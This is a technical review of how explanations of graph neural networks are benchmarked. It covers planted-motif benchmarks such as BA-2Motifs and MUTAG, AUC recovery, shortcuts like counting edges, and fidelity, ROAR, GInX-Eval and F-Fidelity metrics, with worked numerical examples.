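Luo and colleagues built BA-2Motifs to test PGExplainer. Every graph starts as a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, which grows one node at a time and tends to link new nodes to those that already have many neighbours. Half of the graphs then get a five-node cycle, and the other half get a house, which is a square with a triangular roof. This motif determines the label. All nodes have identical features, so a GNN can use only the structure. The 2020 paper gives the number of graphs as 800 in its text and 1,000 in a table, and the extended version, *Towards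 Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives it as 1,000.

The motifs of the two classes differ by a single edge. The house is a five-node cycle with one added edge, the beam between the walls and the roof.

MUTAG here refers to a set of 4,337 molecules. The set of 188 molecules used to test IB-subgraph has the same name. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues disagreed about how to treat the carbon rings in the larger set. The recovery test follows Luo and colleagues in treating the rings as background, so only the -NO₂ and -NH₂ groups count as correct.

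### The recovery score on ten edges

The usual score is the AUC over edges. Take a graph with ten edges, three of them in the motif, and suppose an explainer gives these scores:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | below 0.30 |
| In the motif | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Pairing each of the 3 motif edges with each of the 7 other edges gives 21 pairs. The first two motif edges outrank all seven others, and the third outranks five. So 19 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 19/21, or 90.5%. A tied pair would count as half.

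The AUC doesn't determine which edges to show the user. A threshold of 0.5 shows the whole motif plus two wrong edges, while a threshold of 0.8 shows only two of the motif's three edges. The AUC is 90.5% in both cases because it depends only on how the edges are ranked, and it would stay the same if all ten scores were rescaled to lie between 0.50 and 0.51. It therefore can't show whether a compression term has produced a small selection. Luo and colleagues found that PGExplainer scored about as well without its size and entropy penalties on every synthetic data set except BA-Community.

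The AUC also depends on the number of irrelevant edges. Adding 90 more at the bottom of the ranking would leave the top five unchanged but raise the AUC to 289/291, or 99.3%. In a MUTAG molecule of average size with one -NO₂ group, PGExplainer's original AUC of 87.3% would mean that, on average, 3.7 irrelevant bonds rank above each of the two correct ones, so a user who looked at the top two bonds might well see neither.

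The AUC can also be computed for each graph separately or for the pooled edges of all graphs. Suppose one graph has motif edges scored at 0.9 and other edges at 0.6, and a second graph of the same size has motif edges at 0.5 and other edges at 0.1. Each graph has a perfect ranking, but the pooled AUC is only 75% because the second graph's motif edges score below the first graph's other edges. Pooling is likely to hurt GNNExplainer more than PGExplainer, since GNNExplainer fits each graph's mask separately, without keeping scores comparable across graphs.

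### When the model does not use the motif

The most basic objection is that a marked motif shows how the experimenter assigned the labels, but the GNN may have learned to predict them another way. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raised this objection to the benchmarks then in use. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of these benchmarks' pitfalls. One is that a GNN with two classes needs to recognise only one motif, because a constant bias term can supply the other label by default.

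This can happen on BA-2Motifs. Suppose a GNN predicts "house" when it finds the triangular roof and "cycle" otherwise. A perfectly faithful explainer would give high scores to the three roof edges in a house graph and equal scores to everything else. The roof has half of the house's edges, so the AUC there is 75%. In a cycle graph, no edge is evidence for the prediction, so all edges tie and the AUC is 50%. The faithful explainer averages 62.5%. An explainer that highlighted whole motifs would score much higher, even though it would misdescribe the model.

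A GNN can also classify the graphs without using the motifs. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) noticed that the average number of neighbours per node is exactly 2 in every cycle graph and 2.08 in every house graph. All the graphs have 25 nodes, but the house's extra edge gives house graphs 26 edges, while cycle graphs have 25. Counting edges is therefore enough for perfect accuracy.

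They trained three kinds of GNN on BA-2Motifs, and all three classified every graph correctly. GIN and GC are ordinary message-passing networks, while GESN keeps its message-passing weights random and trains only the part of the network after them. They explained the predictions with GNNExplainer, integrated gradients (IG) and CAM, which computes each node's contribution from the network's last layer. They scored all the explanations against the motif, then scored IG and CAM again with the nodes that have many neighbours as the correct answer. The scores are AUCs over nodes, in percent.

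| GNN | GNNExplainer, motif | IG, motif | CAM, motif | IG, many neighbours | CAM, many neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 36.7 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GIN | 70.4 | 100 | 91.1 | 41.2 | 81.2 |
| GC | 84.3 | 89.3 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN counts neighbours, whereas GIN and GC detect the motif. The evidence is convincing for GESN and GIN, but the results of both explanation methods for GC on this data set fit counting neighbours better, so GC may have been counting too. The IG results are weaker evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, IG tends to favour well-connected nodes when all the features are the same. Still, the choice of network moved GNNExplainer's score from 36.7% to 84.3% without any change in accuracy, so checking that the GNN classifies well is not enough to validate the benchmark.

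The same edge counts show that the motif edges in BA-2Motifs can be found without a GNN. A connected graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has exactly one cycle, so the random part is a tree and every cycle belongs to the motif. A rule that marks every edge lying on a cycle would score 100% in both classes, higher than anything in GSAT's comparison. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) likewise warns that trivial baselines can recover the marked answers of some benchmarks. *GraphFramEx* (2022), which covers node classification, found that the best method on synthetic benchmarks was personalized PageRank, which also depends only on the graph and measures how easily a random walk from one node reaches the others. On tasks with complex graph structure, gradient methods did better.

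### The molecules missing from MUTAG's test

If -NO₂ and -NH₂ are to count as the correct explanation, they should be common in mutagens and rare in harmless molecules. Luo and colleagues say that they checked the rings against both classes, but they report no such count for the groups. There is reason to doubt that the groups are rare, since nearly every amino acid has an -NH₂ group and amino acids are not generally mutagens. Chemists regard the groups as dangerous when they are attached to a ring. A GNN that had learned this would need the ring as evidence, but the benchmark counts marking the ring as an error.

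The explained GNN was 87% accurate on test molecules. If 60% of mutagens and 30% of harmless molecules contained a marked group (invented figures), and the classes were equally common, a GNN that used only these groups would be right 65% of the time. The rest of the explained GNN's accuracy would have to come from parts of the molecule that the benchmark treats as irrelevant. Any paper that uses MUTAG could report the actual counts, which would show how serious this problem is.

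Luo and colleagues leave harmless molecules out of the recovery test because they have no marked motif. Miao and colleagues also leave out mutagens that contain neither group, which they must do to compute an AUC for each molecule, since the score needs at least one correct edge. But the excluded molecules could show whether an explainer marks a motif when there is none, or what the GNN relies on when the familiar groups are absent. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) similarly objects that a good explainer should work for any instance. In that paper's experiments, PGExplainer failed on NCI1, a set of compounds with no marked motifs.

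The GNN misclassifies about one test molecule in eight, which also makes the motif check less reliable. If it classifies a mutagen as harmless, the -NO₂ group is unlikely to be the reason, so an explainer that correctly selects a different subgraph would lose points.

### Why published scores disagree

The table collects recovery AUCs for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer from four papers. The last two are the papers that introduced MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer.

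| Experiments by | PGExplainer, BA-2Motifs | PGExplainer, MUTAG | GNNExplainer, BA-2Motifs | GNNExplainer, MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 92.6 ± 2.1 | 87.3 ± 1.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Miao and colleagues | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 67.9 | 84.3 | 66.0 | 53.9 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 73.4 | 83.2 | – | – |

PGExplainer's score varies by about 25 points on each data set, which is more than most of the improvements claimed for new methods. Rankings also change between papers. On MUTAG, PGExplainer leads GNNExplainer by 30 points in one paper and trails it slightly in another.

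Much of this probably comes from the GNN. Luo and colleagues trained one GNN per data set and explained it ten times, so their ± 1.3 on MUTAG reflects only the randomness of PGExplainer. The ± 17.1 from Miao and colleagues also includes differences between GNNs, since they used a new one for each run. The architectures differ too, because the original GNN takes the maximum over its nodes before predicting, which makes it hard to count edges, whereas GIN usually adds the nodes up. The results for GESN and GIN show that such a difference can change which answer is correct.

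Deliberately changing the GNN can also raise the scores. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trains GNNs to be easier to explain, and reports that GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, all give better explanations of the resulting models, even though the explainers are unchanged. Recovery AUC therefore depends on both the explainer and the GNN, so a paper that tests only one GNN has little basis for ranking explainers in general.

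Scores also depend on when training stops. Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer for 30 epochs on every data set, well past the point at which its explanations began to get worse in the re-test on Mutag. Two papers using the same code could therefore report very different numbers if one stops early and the other trains to convergence. The number of training graphs matters too. PGExplainer's AUC rose and varied less as Luo and colleagues increased the number of training instances from one to 30. In that experiment they also tuned the settings on validation data, which pushed some scores above those in the main results. If such tuning uses the marked motifs, the scores are higher than a user without marked motifs could expect.

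Despite these problems, comparisons within a paper still have some value if the paper runs every explainer on the same set of several GNNs and fixes the stopping rule without looking at the motifs. Comparing a new method's score with one copied from an older paper is much less reliable.

### Benchmarks that close the gaps

Later benchmarks try to make the marked subgraph the only feature a model can use to predict the class. Fontanesi and colleagues include one, HouseColors, where a graph's class depends on whether it contains a green or a blue house. Both classes have the same range of average neighbour counts, so counting edges doesn't help. IG and CAM recover the houses with AUCs between 94.7% and 99.6% for all three GNNs (GESN, GC and GIN). GNNExplainer scores 88.7% for GESN and 84.3% for GC but only 51.7% for GIN. Since IG and CAM find the houses in the same GIN, the low score is very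 likely due to GNNExplainer rather than the model, a conclusion that BA-2Motifs could not have supported.

Faber and colleagues proposed three synthetic tasks to avoid the pitfalls they describe. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* introduces ShapeGGen, which can generate many kinds of graph together with their correct explanations. Across many explainers and tasks, the methods failed when the correct explanation was large. Tests on small motifs like the house and -NO₂ therefore overstate how well explainers work. A size penalty also does the most harm when the correct explanation is large, although methods without one failed too.

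Huang and colleagues built BA-4motifs to test explainers on redundant evidence, with 1,000 graphs and two possible motifs for each label. Under their objective, the best explainer returns one of the motifs present. An AUC that marked every motif as correct would lower its score for leaving out the second, so they introduce a motif coverage rate instead. This rate suits a method that seeks a minimal selection, but the AUC would better suit one that aims to show all the evidence. The choice of score has to depend on the explanation's purpose, which few papers state.

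### Two proposals from 2026

Two attempts to standardize the testing of GNN explanations disagree on whether to use known motifs. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) keep them in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*. Two of their framework's ten measures compare explanations with a known answer where one exists. The others include sufficiency, necessity and robustness to small changes. By their count, 11 of 19 earlier papers tested against known answers, and the original GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers measured no other property of the explanations.

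Their framework uses a common thresholding rule to turn every set of importance scores into a definite subgraph before scoring it. The evaluation therefore accounts for the cut-off, which AUC ignores, and can compare explanations from models whose scores have different scales. The framework leaves out sparsity because, as usually defined, it rewards brevity over faithfulness. That worry is reasonable given the trivial explanations in the previous section, but without sparsity the framework has no direct measure of whether a selection is minimal. The researchers used the results to redesign a graph kernel network, a model that compares its input with learned small graphs, and report better explanations at similar accuracy.

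*Measuring What Matters* does not use known motifs, since the explanation should follow the model. It measures running time, stability (whether repeated runs on the same input agree), the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, and pertinence, which compares the explainer's order of changes with random orders. Across about two million explanations from eight explainers on ten tasks, no explainer was best at everything. Several widely used ones were highly stable but had very poor pertinence.

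That finding is a warning about stability, because an explainer that returned the same irrelevant edges every time would be perfectly stable. But distribution shift can affect pertinence, so a low pertinence score could come from the explainer or from the test. It is hard to tell which without a known answer.

### The case for planted motifs

The main reason to keep planted motifs is that the experimenter controls the generator of a synthetic data set and can find out a good deal about what the GNN uses before testing any explainer. *Zorro* (2021) likens collecting the true explanation of a trained model's prediction to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about", which is impossible. *BAGEL* (2022) adds that it is often unclear whether a model used the marked answer. Both points are right about molecules, where the experimenter has no such control.

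For BA-2Motifs, one could add a single edge to the random part of a cycle graph, so that it has 26 edges, like a house graph, but no house. A GNN that counts edges should change its prediction to "house", while one that relies on the motif should still predict "cycle". One could also redraw the random part while keeping the motif, and discard any GNN whose prediction changes. These checks require only a few extra runs of the model and no explainer. A GNN that passed them might still use only the roof of the house, so the checks should also include graphs with partial motifs. If the GNN passes, a poor recovery score would be much clearer evidence against the explainer than it is now.

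Known motifs can also help check the evaluation measures themselves. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* compares its sufficiency and necessity scores with motif recovery scores on three data sets that have marked motifs, and finds that the two rank explainers in much the same order. The paper concludes that the new scores can be trusted where no motif is available, but three data sets are too few to support this. *GInX-Eval* (2023) scores the marked motif, its exact inverse and random edges as reference points alongside real explainers. A measure is faulty if it fails to score the marked motif above random edges for a GNN that has been shown to rely on that motif.

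## Fidelity: checking explanations by deletion

Most data sets have no planted motif, so researchers usually test an explanation on the model itself. They delete the selected part and measure how far the prediction falls, then keep only the selected part and measure how much of the prediction survives. Let f(G) be the probability that a GNN gives to a label y for graph G, and let G_S be the explanation. Then

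Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without G_S),

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(G_S alone),

both averaged over the test graphs. A faithful explanation should have a high Fidelity+ and a Fidelity− near zero. ERASER uses the same two differences for text and calls them comprehensiveness (delete the rationale) and sufficiency (keep only the rationale). A low sufficiency score therefore means that the rationale is sufficient.

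Papers define Fidelity+ and Fidelity− differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses Fidelity+ for adding the highest-scoring parts to an empty input and Fidelity− for removing them, which is nearly the reverse. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also lists versions that use labels instead of probabilities. The probability of sufficiency is the share of graphs that keep their label when only the explanation remains, and the probability of necessity is the share that lose it when the explanation is removed. Both are related to, but simpler than, the scores that Azzolin and colleagues use in their proofs.

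Fidelity+ also depends on the choice of y. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses the true label. If the GNN gets a graph wrong, deleting the evidence for its wrong answer raises the probability of the true label, so a perfect explanation of the mistake has a negative Fidelity+. Using the predicted label avoids this.

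### How the scores depend on size

Suppose a molecule has 12 bonds, two of them N–O bonds in an -NO₂ group. The GNN's probability for "mutagenic" is 0.1, plus 0.35 for each N–O bond present and 0.01 for each of the other ten bonds present, so its probability for the whole molecule is 0.9.

| Selection | Bonds | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one N–O bond | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
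| both N–O bonds | 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| both N–O bonds and four others | 6 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| six random bonds, on average | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| the whole molecule | 12 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |

Six random bonds score better than a single N–O bond on both measures, and the whole molecule scores best. The last column is the characterization score, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives as the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. This combined score still depends on the size of the selection, because both fidelity scores improve as the selection grows.

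Fidelity+ and Fidelity− add up to 0.8 in every row because each bond contributes independently. The two scores give separate information only when parts interact, for example when either of two -NO₂ groups would be enough to produce the prediction.

A fair comparison therefore needs equal sparsity, the share of the input that the explanation leaves out. At 50% sparsity, the selection with both N–O bonds scores higher than the random one, 0.74 against 0.40, as it should. But fixing the size prevents GSAT and similar methods from selecting more from one molecule than from another. The alternative is to compute the scores at many sizes and compare the curves. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses sizes from 5% to 95% of the input, in steps of 5 percentage points. An average over such a curve doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off, but about half of it comes from selections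 that cover most of the input, which no user would want as an explanation.

### Lost evidence or a strange input

Deleting part of an input can lower the prediction through the same distribution shift that misleads post hoc explainers, even though a deletion score counts the whole fall as lost evidence. Zheng and colleagues show this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their network classified 73.2% of the intact images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.7% when a random 5% of the pixels were set to zero, and to 41.8% when 10% were. After further training on images with missing pixels, the network scored 73.0% with 10% of the pixels missing. Nearly all the evidence was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed because the gaps were unfamiliar. A recurrent network that classified the sentiment of sentences was much less sensitive, losing 2.6 points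 when 10% of the words were missing.

Keeping only the explanation is a far larger change. In one MUTAG molecule, keeping only the -NO₂ group lowered the probability of the true label by 0.627, which makes the group a very poor explanation by Fidelity−. Keeping a deliberately wrong selection raised the probability by 0.030. The wrong selection also had the higher Fidelity+, at 0.697 against 0.619. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. That is likely, but these scores alone can't rule out that the GNN used the "wrong" bonds.

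They also construct a case where the right answer is certain. A classifier says "yes" only if a graph contains a particular long cycle and has a normal number of edges. The cycle is the perfect explanation, but by itself it has too few edges, so the classifier says "no". Deleting the cycle also produces "no". Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are then equal, and their difference, which is often used as an overall score, is 0. A random half of the edges scores 0 as well, because it breaks the cycle in both the kept and the deleted part. (The paper gives the random selection a positive score when most graphs contain the cycle, but its own definitions lead to 0.)

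*GInX-Eval* reports similar failures on ordinary benchmarks, using a faithfulness score that rises as Fidelity− approaches zero. On BA-2Motifs, random edges had the highest score. On MNISTbin, a set of digit images turned into graphs, the exact inverse of the marked answer had the highest score. On MUTAG, the GNN's vectors for explanations of toxic molecules were closer to its vectors for harmless molecules than to its vectors for toxic ones.

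Few papers correct for this distribution shift. A table by Proszewska and Siddharth lists 16 earlier papers on GNN explanations that measure sufficiency, and 14 of them don't account for it. MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer repair how explainers are trained, but that doesn't fix the test, which still runs the original GNN on fragments.

### Retraining after deletion: ROAR and GInX-Eval

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR). An explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The tester then deletes the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 10%, from every image and trains a new network on the damaged images. Because this network was trained on images with gaps, a drop in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image can't replace. In a test on artificial data,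 accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone, when deletion began to reach the informative ones.

The test takes a lot of compute because it requires training new networks for each explainer at each deletion level. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* repeated every setting five times. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained 120 networks to compare eight methods at five levels with three runs each, and left out ImageNet because it would have taken too much compute.

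ROAR has separated explainers clearly in some experiments. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10 with IBA and InputIBA, a version that scores the input pixels. For integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. IBA and InputIBA did much better, though slightly worse than one other method and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions. Smoothing InputIBA's heatmap closed the gap. When pixels are deleted according to a smooth map, whole regions disappear, so the new network can't fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours. ROAR scores therefore depend partly on the shape of an explanation.

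A more basic problem is that the new model can use different evidence. Suppose again that X₂ is a copy of X₁ and that the original model uses only X₁. After X₁ is removed, a new model learns to use X₂ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives no credit for X₁, the one bit that the original model used. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR measures how well an explainer finds the key features of a data set more than how well it explains a particular model.

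*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can also provide a cue to the label. If an explainer deletes exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, it leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, and the new network can learn to recognize that shape. A better explanation leaves a more recognizable hole. This is another case of label encoding, but here it makes a good explanation look bad.

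GInX-Eval adapts ROAR to graphs. It deletes the top 10%, 20% and so on of an explainer's edges, fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced training graphs at each level t, and reports

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy.

A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first. It sums the increases in GInX from one level to the next, each weighted by 1 − t. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% in the first step, EdgeRank is 0.40, but if the same fall comes between 80% and 90% deletion, the score is only 0.08.

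In this test, most existing explainers did no better than randomly chosen edges across six data sets. GNNExplainer and most explainers that train a network to produce masks did better than gradient-based methods. GraphFramEx reported better results for gradient-based methods, but on node classification, so its findings do not necessarily conflict with these.

Fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch, but the objections to ROAR still apply. Suppose an explainer picks five motif edges in every BA-2Motifs graph. Deleting them leaves 20 edges in a cycle graph and 21 in a house graph. A fine-tuned GNN could learn to classify every graph correctly by counting edges, even if the original GNN had relied on the motif. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't establish that the original GNN made its predictions without using the deleted edges.

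### Random partial deletion: robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues leave the GNN unchanged and make the deletions smaller. Their robust Fidelity+ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ = 0.1 and keeps all other edges. Robust Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with probability α₂ = 0.9. Both average the change in the prediction over 50 random draws. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves the graph unchanged, so every explanation scores zero.

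To test the scores, they made explanations of known quality by removing between 0 and 90% of the true motif's edges and adding between 0 and 90% of the other edges. The table shows how well each score reproduced the known order of quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse.

| GNN and data | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
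| GCN, Tree-Cycles | −0.23 | 0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | 0.19 | 1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large and requires no retraining, but the test is easier than it looks because Zheng and colleagues computed each correlation with the share of added edges held fixed, then averaged the results. A measure therefore only had to rank six levels of damage to the motif, and could do well without penalising irrelevant edges. The researchers concede that the whole graph still gets the best possible score and that the new measures can't solve this.

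The one failure was GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly to node classification, but this network was 97% accurate on test nodes. It may have recognised grid nodes by something other than the grid's edges, in which case the fidelity scores are right and the "known" order is wrong for this model.

The results also depend on the deletion rate. On Tree-Cycles, robust Fidelity+ ranked the explanations in the wrong direction once α₁ exceeded 0.2. Someone with planted motifs can find a rate that works, but a user without them has no obvious way to choose one. Small explanations are also hard to score. With α₁ = 0.1, a two-bond explanation stays whole in 81% of the draws, so most draws provide no information about it. In the MUTAG example, the -NO₂ group scored only slightly better than the wrong selection, with 0.092 against 0.056 for deletion and 0.303 against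 0.352 for keeping, where lower is better. Randomly losing a tenth of the bonds outside the -NO₂ group still lowered the probability by 0.303, so this GNN is sensitive even to slight damage.

For IB explanations, the larger drawback is that the test no longer measures sufficiency. In a MUTAG molecule of average size, robust Fidelity− keeps the two bonds of the -NO₂ group and about 26 of the other 29. A good score shows that the prediction doesn't depend much on any particular few of the other 29, but it doesn't show that the two selected bonds would be enough.

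### Fine-tuning on random gaps: F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity copies the model and fine-tunes the copy once on inputs with up to 10% of their parts missing at random. To score an explanation, it deletes a random half of the explanation, but never more than 10% of the input, and averages over 50 draws. For the keep score, it deletes from the rest of the input under the same limit. Because the parts missing in training are chosen at random, the copy can't learn to infer the label from which parts are missing. The same is true of EVAL-X, which removes far larger portions of the input.

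The experiments cover images, time series and text, but no graphs. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's output to get explanations of known quality. The table shows how well the deletion score recovered the order of the noise levels, averaged over all explanation sizes, where 1 again means perfect agreement. SmoothGrad-squared and LayerCAM are two more image explainers, and SST2 contains sentences from film reviews.

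| Data and explainer | Fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2, integrated gradients | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is at least as good as the others in every row, though its 0.26 for LayerCAM is poor. On the sentences, plain fidelity already works perfectly, which fits the network's low sensitivity to missing words. The paper sensibly recommends first testing the model on inputs with random parts removed, and using plain fidelity if the model stays accurate.

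ROAR may almost perfectly reverse the known order on CIFAR-100 because Grad-CAM highlights a compact region. Deleting that region may leave a hole that follows the object's outline and reveals the class to the retrained network. Adding noise to the explanation scatters the hole and removes that cue. Plain fidelity may fail for a different reason, since scattered gaps seem to disrupt an ordinary image network more than one compact gap does. The known order is also open to doubt here, because noise makes an explanation worse only if the explanation was good to begin with, and nobody established that Grad-CAM was faithful to this network.

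The limit on deletions also helps with the size problem. Suppose an input has 100 parts, of which 20 matter. If the explanation consists of those 20, F-Fidelity deletes 10 parts, all of which matter. If the explanation grows to 50 parts, F-Fidelity still deletes only 10, of which four matter on average, and if it grows to the whole input, the average drops to two. The deletion score therefore falls when an explanation includes too much, whereas Fidelity+ keeps rising. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for explainers that rank the parts correctly, and they used it to recover the share of an image that a coloured digit occupied, between 10% and 25%. However, the keep score is still a perfect zero when the explanation is the whole input.

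F-Fidelity is also faster than ROAR. For two explainers on Tiny ImageNet, it took 4,026 seconds in total, compared with 7,378 for ROAR, and F-Fidelity would need no new training for each further explainer.

The fine-tuned copy is still not the model that the user wants explained. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on intact inputs for the CIFAR-100 network in the table, but lowered it from 50.3% to 46.9% for a vision transformer and raised it from 82.2% to 86.4% for one time-series network. With larger training gaps, the copy handled missing pixels better but agreed less with the original's predictions. Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the original and the copy and found them similar, but this is weak evidence that the two models work alike, because they can use different details in the same region. Reporting how often the copy agrees with the original on the inputs used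 in the test would be more informative.

Because of the 10% limit, F-Fidelity, like robust fidelity, never tests the model on the explanation alone. The limit would allow three deletions in an average MUTAG molecule.

### Perfect sufficiency by construction

For a self-explaining model such as Sparse IB, distribution shift is not a problem, but the sufficiency score is nearly useless. The predictor already receives only the selected sentences, so deleting the rest doesn't change its input or output. The score is therefore zero, the best possible value, for every text.

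The score is a perfect zero whatever the selection contains. Liu and colleagues found a case where the whole rationale for a positive beer review was a full stop, and that rationale gets a perfect score. L2X's single pixel also gets one when L2X's own predictor is used for scoring. In both cases the selector makes the real decision, which the test does not cover.

Deleting the selection doesn't reliably reveal a code either. If the selector runs again on the remaining text, it can select another full stop to signal the same label, so comprehensiveness is zero. A selector that doesn't use a code gets the same result on a review that praises the beer twice. If the tester instead gives the remaining text to the predictor, that text may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data, which reintroduces distribution shift. Detecting a code requires an evaluator that wasn't trained jointly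 with the selector, such as EVAL-X.

GSAT doesn't automatically get a perfect sufficiency score, because its predictor still receives most of the graph through the soft mask. Differences in sufficiency between GSAT and Sparse IB would therefore reflect their designs more than the quality of their explanations.

### Do the scores agree on which explainer is best?

Fidelity rankings of explanation methods often depend on how edges are deleted. GInX-Eval compared removing edges outright with setting their weights to zero. Although the explanations and the GNN were the same, the three most faithful methods differed between the two on every data set except Benzene. Neither ranking matched how well the methods recovered the marked motifs.

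The two halves of fidelity, the keep score and the deletion score, can also contradict each other. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain fidelity's keep score recovered the known order perfectly, while its deletion score nearly reversed it. On Boiler, a data set for detecting boiler faults, the keep score was the weaker half, with a correlation of 0.22 for plain fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. Papers that each report only one half could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they choose different halves.

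The pertinence score in *Measuring What Matters* is meant to separate the quality of an explanation from the damage done by removing any edges at all. The test removes edges in the explainer's order until the label changes, up to a maximum of 100, and does the same in random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more than a random order has. Both orders remove the same number of edges at each step, which controls for the amount of damage but not for how the removed edges are arranged in the graph. No explainer was best on every measure, but some were consistently on the Pareto front, meaning that no rival did better on one of two measures without doing worse on the other. The results therefore support choosing an explainer for a particular need rather than ranking explainers overall.

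Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* that deleting edges one at a time has its own weakness, because it misses their joint effects. Deleting both N–O bonds of an -NO₂ group, for example, can change the output far more than the sum of the changes from deleting each bond alone. Their explainer divides the graph into groups, deletes each group whole, and keeps any group whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average single-edge deletion does. That threshold favours large groups, since removing ten edges usually lowers the output more than removing one, whether or not the ten contain the evidence. Comparing each group with random groups of the same size would be fairer.

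Scores from different models are even harder to compare. If one GNN assigns its predictions a probability of 0.99 and another assigns the same predictions 0.60, Fidelity+ can reach 0.99 for the first but only 0.60 for the second. Proszewska and Siddharth therefore consider such scores meaningful for comparing explainers of one fixed model but unreliable for comparing across models. This problem affects most comparisons between self-explaining models, because each method has its own predictor.
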